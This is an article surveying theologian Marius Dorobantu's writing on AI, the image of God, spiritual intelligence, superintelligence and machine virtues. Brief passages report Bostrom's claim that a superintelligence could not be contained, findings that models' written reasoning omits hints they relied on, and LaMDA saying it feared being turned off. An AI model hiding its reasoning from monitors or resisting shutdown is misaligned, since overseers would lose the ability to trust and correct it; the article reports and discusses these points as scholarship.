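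Capacities also matter, as they did in Dorobantu's thesis, above all the capacity to see oneself and others as persons. He thinks this depends on a reflective, conceptual kind of consciousness, in which people know things and know that they know them. So the conceptual mind is necessary for being a person, even though it has to recede in prayer.

The paper also bears on the claim in his thesis that AI research, the human sciences and theology arrived at relationality independently. Watts and Dorobantu trace the idea through philosophy, psychoanalysis and theology from the 1950s on, and compare its emergence with evolution, where similar features can arise in unrelated species. Some of their examples do look independent, such as the Scottish philosopher John Macmurray and the Orthodox theologian Vladimir Lossky, who came to similar views at almost the same time, probably without knowing of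 each other.

But the two authors also suspect that the spirit of the age made the idea attractive. If a common mood explains why scholars agree on it, their agreement is much weaker evidence that it is true. In the late nineteenth century, scholars across several fields also agreed on individualism.

In the paper, Watts and Dorobantu do not rule out that a robot could become a person, but they deny that ChatGPT has any relational intelligence, because it "has no knowledge of its conversation partner" and only responds to what the partner says. This was questionable even in 2023. What people say reveals a lot about them, and picking up on it helps a program predict how a conversation will continue. Chatbots can now also remember users from one conversation to the next. Yet Watts and Dorobantu credit Wilks's older companions with a limited knowledge of the user, even though the computer did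 not fully understand that knowledge, and by that standard a current chatbot should easily qualify.

### Could a machine be spiritually intelligent?

Dorobantu put this question to a workshop at VU Amsterdam in December 2022. He returned to the comparison in "Spiritual and Artificial Intelligence", his chapter in *Perspectives on Spiritual Intelligence* (2024), a book he edited with Watts for Routledge. The book grew out of the ISSR project. Its fifteen chapters treat spiritual intelligence in naturalistic terms, as a way of engaging with reality rather than a magical ability to reach the supernatural.

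This definition makes the question about machines easier to ask, because it concerns whether a robot deals with this world as a spiritually mature person does, not whether it can contact another one. Embodiment, participation and relationships concern how a being lives, and a machine could write excellent prayers without any of them, so a positive answer is still a long way off.

Dorobantu and Watts (2024), in *Artificial and Spiritual Intelligence*, count spiritual intelligence among the kinds of human thinking that "still elude automation". They also restate Dorobantu's view that human-level AI would not be humanlike. They say they are less interested in whether AI can attain spiritual intelligence than in what the comparison teaches people about themselves.

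*Artificial and Spiritual Intelligence* is a special issue of *Christian Perspectives on Science and Technology*, with eleven papers from an ISSR conference held in Swindon, England, in June 2023. The project team did not all agree. In one of the papers, team member Harris Wiseman argues that generative AI cannot replace a spiritual companion. Watts had never claimed that it could do so in every way, but he expected it to be a valuable supplement.

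Two other papers address the problem that some people can't take part in the relationships on which Dorobantu bases his account of the image of God. Bouman argues that people with profound intellectual disabilities may have spiritual intelligence, because it is relational and other people can help sustain it. Petre Maican, writing about dementia, revives the idea of the *nous*, which early Christian writers understood as an intuitive faculty for communion with God. He thinks it survives when memory and reasoning fail. Both accounts include people whom a stricter one would leave out, but Maican's relies on a capacity inside the person that no doctor could detect, so it is closer to the substantive interpretation than to Dorobantu's relational one.

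Dorobantu also contributed a paper on the virtues of AI to the issue. In September 2024 he edited the *Zygon* section *Religious Robots* on his own. It includes his article on whether robots could become religious.

### Repose, Insight, Activity

The second Templeton-funded project tests some of these ideas on people. "Repose, Insight, Activity: A Trinity of Spiritual Exercises" runs from September 2024 to August 2027 with a grant of $497,959. Watts directs it, and Dorobantu and John Groeger of Nottingham Trent University are co-directors.

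Most research of this kind looks at one spiritual exercise at a time. In *A New ISSR Research Grant from TWCF*, Watts explains that his team wants to compare three because it suspects they improve well-being in different ways. The team predicts that the exercises will feel different in the short term but may have similar long-term benefits. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Repose, Insight, Activity* sets out the three comparisons.

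| Spiritual exercise | What the team expects it to engage | Comparison activity |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to plainsong at Compline, the Anglican night service | The senses, and through them the intuitive subsystem | Listening to madrigals |
| Tai chi | Body and limbs, and through them the intuitive subsystem | Karate |
| "Wonder", an arts-based service at Coventry Cathedral | Sensation and movement together with reflection | Discussing art and human experience without the spirituality |

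The study has a crossover design, which normally means that the same people try both the exercise and its comparison, reducing the effect of differences between individuals. The comparison activities are well chosen. Karate, for example, is also a martial art that takes practice and concentration, so if tai chi did more for people, exercise alone would not explain the difference well.

Participants will still know whether they are at a church service or listening to madrigals, and those who expect a service to do them good may report that it did. Any benefit will also be hard to attribute to a particular subsystem, since the three exercises differ in setting and company as well as in how they engage the mind. Similar long-term benefits would fit the team's prediction, but they would fit equally well with the simpler idea that people benefit from doing something calming together every week.

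The team does not appear to have published any results by late 2026.

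## Views on superintelligence, alignment and machine minds, 2022 to 2026

Dorobantu's view of the risks from advanced AI appears mainly in the conclusion of *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, his prize-winning 2022 article. He accepts Nick Bostrom's argument that people could not contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because it would see through whatever they planned. He worries that machines might cause harm while trying to do exactly what somebody asked, since a value obvious to a person may not be obvious to a computer. He doesn't expect them to rebel as they do in films.

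Researchers in AI alignment try to give AI systems goals and values compatible with human ones, so that even a system nobody controlled would not do great damage. Dorobantu calls the problem crucial, but points out that no set of values is common to all cultures, so somebody has to choose which values to use. He thinks religious traditions should have a say because they represent so many people and have reflected on human values for centuries.

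Giving religions a say is hard to object to, but it doesn't help much in choosing values. Religions disagree about values too, and many believers hold that some values should never change. In their article on moral orthoses, Dorobantu and Wilks had warned against letting any one generation make its values permanent. A designer who followed both pieces of advice would still need a way to settle disagreements, and Dorobantu doesn't suggest one.

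Some religious leaders have since joined the debate. Stoian (2026), in *„Apocalipsa IA”, o preocupare majoră pentru Papa Leon*, reports that the Vatican wants global rules for AI and has warned that countries cannot act alone. Those rules would apply to governments and companies, whereas Dorobantu was writing about a machine's own values.

### A superintelligence that spares humanity

Dorobantu's main complaint about the alignment debate is that people seldom ask whether anybody should build a superintelligence. He argues that they are so busy preventing a catastrophe that they assume a superintelligence that didn't kill anyone would be good. He writes that if alignment succeeded, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) fed everyone, supplied their energy and solved their hard problems while they spent their time on pleasanter things, "we would effectively be ASI's pets".

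A pet can be healthy, safe and loved and still have no say in how the household runs. Dorobantu admits that it is hard to argue against ending poverty and sickness. He thinks many people would still feel something was wrong, and that they could not explain the feeling without asking what a good life is, whether vulnerability and suffering have any value, and why freedom matters more than comfort. He considers these questions theological and sees them as a way for theology to enter the wider discussion of technology.

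He exaggerates in saying that this danger goes "completely unnoticed". Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is about something very like it, and Dorobantu alludes to the title. But the worry is a good one. Part of it is about power, and an aligned superintelligence could deal with that part by leaving decisions to people, if they valued making them. Bostrom's oracle, which only answers questions, would leave people more power than his sovereign, which governs.

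The other part, about having nothing difficult left to do, is harder to prevent through design. Someone who knows a machine could cure a disease within a week may not want to spend thirty years looking for the cure. Yet hardly anyone would want to keep the disease just to keep the research meaningful. Dorobantu would need to explain which hardships are worth keeping, and he doesn't do so in the article.

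Christians who object to depending on a superintelligence face a particular difficulty, because they believe they already depend on God, a far greater intelligence, and don't usually find this degrading. Dorobantu could reply, with Stăniloae, that God leaves people real work to do and wants their free cooperation. In that case dependence itself is not the problem, and a superintelligence that left people real work would be much less objectionable.

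### Nearer dangers

In his 2022 interview with IQads, Dorobantu spends more time on problems that already exist. He asks whether the user, the seller, the company, the programmer or the government is responsible if a self-driving car injures someone. He also asks how people can keep the last word on parole, loans, hiring and medical treatment when it would be so tempting to leave these decisions to an algorithm. He objects that a few companies make huge profits because they control most of the data, computing power and talent. Because everyone who goes online helps improve the algorithms, he asks whether AI should count partly as a public good.

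Dorobantu considers profiling a subtler danger. The more an algorithm knows about someone's friends, food and irritations, the better it can serve them, and the harder it is for them to tell whether a decision was their own. People who let software choose for them may also lose the ability to choose, just as drivers who always follow Google Maps may lose their sense of direction.

Dorobantu's larger fear is "infantilization". Someone used to instant service might come to think that technology, and even other people, exist only to meet his needs, and become furious when a website takes more than two seconds to load. This is a smaller version of the worry about pets, and it could happen without a superintelligence.

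The same fear leads Dorobantu to take robot rights seriously. He argues for caution because nobody can be sure that a future robot would have no consciousness at all. His other argument applies even if robots feel nothing. People who treat machines with respect and compassion practise virtues that they will also use with each other, while people who get used to abusing machines may treat each other worse. Immanuel Kant made much the same argument against cruelty to animals.

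The argument from virtue supports good manners better than it supports rights, because a right would belong to the robot, while all the benefit here goes to people. The argument also depends on habits carrying over from machines to humans, and Dorobantu offers no evidence that they do. Politeness may do little about infantilisation, because somebody can say "please" to a voice assistant all day and still expect everything immediately.

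### How the forecasts have fared

Although Dorobantu told IQads that predicting AI was unwise, he expected self-driving cars to make significant progress in the coming years and to reach almost complete automation in the medium term. He was right about the progress. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its own analyses have found that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Complete automation is further off, because the cars only drive in areas that the company has mapped and tested.

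Dorobantu predicted that AI would not understand human concepts any time soon. He doubted that more data or computing power could solve the problem, and thought that solving it might require a completely new paradigm in place of deep learning, which learns from huge numbers of examples. As evidence, he cited a test by the AI researcher Gary Marcus, in which an image generator could draw an astronaut riding a horse but not a horse riding an astronaut.

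This forecast looks much worse now. By July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. They solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Developers have added new training methods since 2022, so data and computing power don't explain all of the progress, but the systems still use deep learning.

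Marcus's kind of test still has some use, because even very capable models sometimes fail at things people find easy. But these failures are better evidence for Dorobantu's thesis that human-level AI need not be humanlike than for this forecast.

Dorobantu could say that he meant understanding "in the true sense of the word", which may require a conscious mind. In that case, no AI's performance could prove him wrong, but an AI's failure to draw a horse on an astronaut would not have been evidence for his view either.

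He also suggested that trying to build human-level AI would be informative whether it succeeded or failed. If humans were biological mechanisms, one would expect success, while an unexplained failure might mean that they are something more. His own thesis that a machine can reach human-level results in a non-humanlike way weakens this argument, because such a success would reveal little about how humans work. Failure would also be ambiguous, because engineers fail for many ordinary reasons.

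### A conscious AI and its virtues

*A for Artificial, but Also Alien* supposes that a machine has become conscious and can choose between actions, and asks what virtues it could have. Dorobantu wants to know what being good would involve for the machine itself, which he thinks depends on at least five differences between its life and a human one. He sets aside whether it would behave well by human standards.

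- **Body.** Human instincts come from a biological body and a long evolutionary history, and a robot would have neither.
- **Needs.** Nobody knows whether a robot with a low battery would feel anything like hunger, or how curiosity would work in a creature with direct access to databases.
- **Perception.** A robot might recognise people by the signals from their phones, and detect their breathing and heartbeat from small disturbances in the Wi-Fi.
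- **Self-knowledge.** People see only a little of what goes on in their own minds and forget most of what happens to them. A machine might have complete access to its own workings and remember everything.
- **Time.** Electronic signals travel faster than nerve impulses. If machines thought 10,000 times faster than people, as Lovelock expected, watching humans might feel to them like watching a garden grow.

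One of the virtues Dorobantu imagines in a machine is "quasi-infinite patience", since a machine that doesn't age could think about a decision indefinitely. He cautions that such a machine might do nothing in a crisis that called for quick action. He adds that human patience means overcoming the urge to act at once, so "something seems" lost when there is no such urge.

Dorobantu uses Aristotle's division of virtues into moral and intellectual ones, but Aristotle would only partly agree with him about whether patience requires inner resistance to be a virtue. For Aristotle, someone who behaves well while fighting a strong temptation is self-controlled, but the better person no longer feels the temptation. By that standard, a teacher who calmly explains fractions for the tenth time is more virtuous than one who has to suppress irritation. But Aristotle also thought it absurd to praise the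 gods for temperance, since they have no bad appetites. The calm teacher has a nature that can become impatient, and has trained it. If a machine never had such a nature, its patience is closer to the durability of a bridge than to a moral virtue.

The machine may not find waiting easy, though. If it thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, a minute spent waiting for a reply would feel like almost a week. Dorobantu treats this extra time as a reason for the machine to be patient, but it could just as well make the machine terribly bored. A machine that could be bored would have something to overcome, so its patience would be a virtue in his sense.

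At the end of the article, Dorobantu notices that most of his alien virtues, including infinite patience, are ones monotheists attribute to God. This makes the requirement that virtue involve inner resistance awkward for a theologian, because either God's patience is not a virtue or a being can be patient without a struggle. He could say that God's goodness differs in kind from human virtue, but then the same could be true of the machine's goodness.

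### Transparent minds

Two of the other virtues concern openness. Dorobantu suggests that designers could make an AI record every step of its decisions, so that anyone could trace them. He also thinks it "highly likely" that a conscious AI would be fully aware of its own thinking, because it would have complete access to its algorithms, states and memories.

Current models fall well short of the first suggestion. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, which people can monitor, but researchers have found that this written reasoning is often incomplete. For example, a model may rely on a hint in the question and never mention it. This suggests that making an AI transparent would take effort, but it doesn't refute Dorobantu, who wrote only that designers *could* do it.

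A machine might understand itself perfectly and still hide its thoughts from everyone else. Dorobantu takes the idea of full self-access from John McCarthy, an AI pioneer who hoped to build machines that reasoned in logic. Such a machine could look up its beliefs as sentences. A neural network's knowledge is spread over a vast number of numerical settings, and reading them all would not give it self-understanding, just as a complete brain scan would not give a patient insight into her relationships.

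### Who has to prove what about consciousness?

In a note to the same article, Dorobantu says he is inclined to put the burden of proof on people who think AI could never become conscious, because nobody has a good theory of why humans or animals are conscious. He doesn't argue that machines will become conscious.

The missing theory is also a problem for anyone who says that machines will definitely be conscious. Dorobantu's rule is reasonable mainly because "never" is a strong claim. To defend it, someone would have to know what consciousness requires and that no future machine could have it. Doubting that today's chatbots are conscious takes much less knowledge.

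In *Could Robots Become Religious?* (2024), Dorobantu calls sentience in current systems improbable because they are algorithmic and humans still understand very well how they work. Neither reason is strong, because he had conceded in 2022 that science might describe human beings as algorithmic too, and in his article on virtues he refers to AI "black boxes" too complicated to untangle. His stronger point is that a chatbot can imitate the people whose writing it learned from, much like Lumbreras's cockatoo, so what it says about itself is poor evidence for or against its sentience.

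Other Christian writers are more confident in ruling out machine consciousness. In *Can AI Ever Be Human?*, O'Hara and Umbrello (2026) draw on the Catholic philosopher Bernard Lonergan's account of human knowing as experience, understanding and judgment to argue that machines can simulate human behaviour but can't become genuinely conscious. They at least try to meet the burden of proof. Dorobantu could answer that even if no machine will ever know things as humans do, it might be conscious in some other way.

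Dorobantu may disagree less with the theologian Vinay Samuel. According to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, Samuel said that AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are. Dorobantu thinks that is very probably true, but he leaves room for a consciousness that isn't like ours.

### Could a robot be religious?

*Could Robots Become Religious?* begins with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that a chatbot called LaMDA was sentient. The program had mentioned God, said it feared being turned off and called itself a "spiritual person". Lemoine was also a priest, and he admitted that his beliefs had influenced his conclusion. Dorobantu had expected religious people to be less willing than others to see a person in a machine, and would like researchers to study whether they are actually more willing.

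Dorobantu finds theology surprisingly open to religious robots, since God is free and a loving God would presumably want a relationship with any creature capable of one. He thinks the robot would have to be conscious and intelligent enough to take another's point of view, and that it might also need some human limitations, such as mortality. Elsewhere in *Religious robots*, the philosopher Pim Haselager also considers understanding and sentience necessary for authentic religion, and he holds that AI completely lacks both.

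In his theological argument, Dorobantu reasons that God's choice of humanity was not arbitrary, because God chose humans as the only creatures capable of this kind of relationship. This weakens one of his reasons for favouring the relational interpretation in 2022, which was that it based human dignity on relationships with God and other people rather than on intellectual ability. If God chooses creatures for their abilities, dignity again depends on ability. A robot with the same abilities could then expect the same invitation, and humans would no longer be unique in receiving it.

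The evolution of religion makes Dorobantu more sceptical. He relies on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who thinks religion began in a "shamanic" phase of ritual and trance-dancing. When people sing and dance in time together, their brains release endorphins, natural painkillers that also help groups bond. Doctrines came much later, when people settled in large communities and needed to trust strangers. Dunbar estimates that a person can keep track of only about 150 people, and shared beliefs let much larger groups cooperate.

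Dorobantu concludes that science fiction wrongly treats reasoning as the foundation of religion. In Isaac Asimov's story "Reason", a robot can't believe that inferior humans built it, so it reasons its way to worshipping the space station's energy converter. Dorobantu considers this kind of thinking only the top layer of religion. He thinks a robot probably wouldn't develop the layer underneath, because it has no endorphins and none of the troubles that ritual helped early humans to bear.

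This argument depends a good deal on Dunbar being right. In his 2021 article on cognitive vulnerability, Dorobantu used the rival idea that religion began when people saw intention behind natural events. He grants that if religion started as an explanation of the world, a conscious AI might develop something similar. The evolutionary history of a species also doesn't settle what each believer needs. And if God revealed himself to a robot, the robot would not have to invent religion. The evolutionary argument therefore makes it unlikely that robots would develop *humanlike* religion on their own, and Dorobantu limits his conclusion to roughly that.

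His chapter for the *Cambridge Companion to Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, *Artificial Intelligence and Christianity* (2024), reviews Christian views on whether intelligent machines could be selves, share in the image of God, develop their own theologies or be saved. It then examines what people's desire to create an intelligent "other" reveals about them. *The Ethics of Everything*, AI and Faith's review of the book, highlights his description of AI as a "techno-mirror", an idea he takes from the theologian Philip Hefner. AI shows people their own longings and anxieties, and would do so even if no machine ever became conscious.

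### Language, and a book in press

In March 2025, Dorobantu was still lecturing on his older subject, in a talk announced in Lund University's *Human distinctiveness, imago Dei, and the quest for human-level artificial intelligence* (2025). He has since turned to language. In a TEDx talk, reported that September in VU Amsterdam's *AI works better than it should. Why?* (2025), he asked why chatbots have abilities that surprise even their designers. Dorobantu's *AI and Theological Education* (2026), presented at the Amsterdam Baptist Seminary in February, again covered language, along with human distinctiveness and the ethics of generative AI.

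*The Word Made Code*, VU Amsterdam's abstract of a lecture Dorobantu gave at the Faraday Institute in April 2026, gives the fullest outline of his new position. Christians and Jews speak of the *Logos*, the creative word through which God brought an ordered world into being. Dorobantu argues that language models work so well because language really is as rich as this idea suggests, containing meaning and intelligence as well as grammar. He says the models acquire surprising capacities "simply by processing vast quantities of human text". This is quite a change from 2022, when he doubted how far more data could improve them.

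A less theological explanation is that people have written about almost everything, so a program that learns to predict their writing has to pick up a lot about the world. Similar methods also work on photographs and positions in Go, which suggests that language is not the whole explanation. Dorobantu could reply that, as the abstract implies, everything in the universe is linguistic because God spoke it into being. But then success with any kind of data would support his theory, and it would no longer explain why *language* models in particular do so well.

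He also thinks the power of language makes it dangerous to automate. In his view, human speech comes from embodied life and somebody is responsible for it, whereas AI text is fluent but nobody means it. Dorobantu fears that AI text will build up as "linguistic pollution", like the synthetic "forever chemicals" known as PFAS, and damage the way people learn to think and become themselves. He asks individuals and society to show restraint with generative AI rather than reject it.

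The comparison of AI-written text to PFAS helps explain why restraint probably has to be collective. A single AI-written email does no more harm than a single molecule, so individuals have little reason to hold back. The comparison is weaker as an account of the harm, because a text has to be read to have an effect, whereas PFAS can affect people who have never heard of them. If language is as full of meaning as Dorobantu says, it is unclear why a good paragraph should lose its value because a machine arranged the words. He would answer that the reader is no longer in touch with another person. That seems to matter for a letter of condolence but much less for a manual.

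Cambridge University Press is due to publish Dorobantu's first book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Image of God*, whose subtitle is a question about whether people are more than intelligent machines. His VU Amsterdam profile still listed it as in press in May 2026, and it did not appear to have been published or reviewed by early December.
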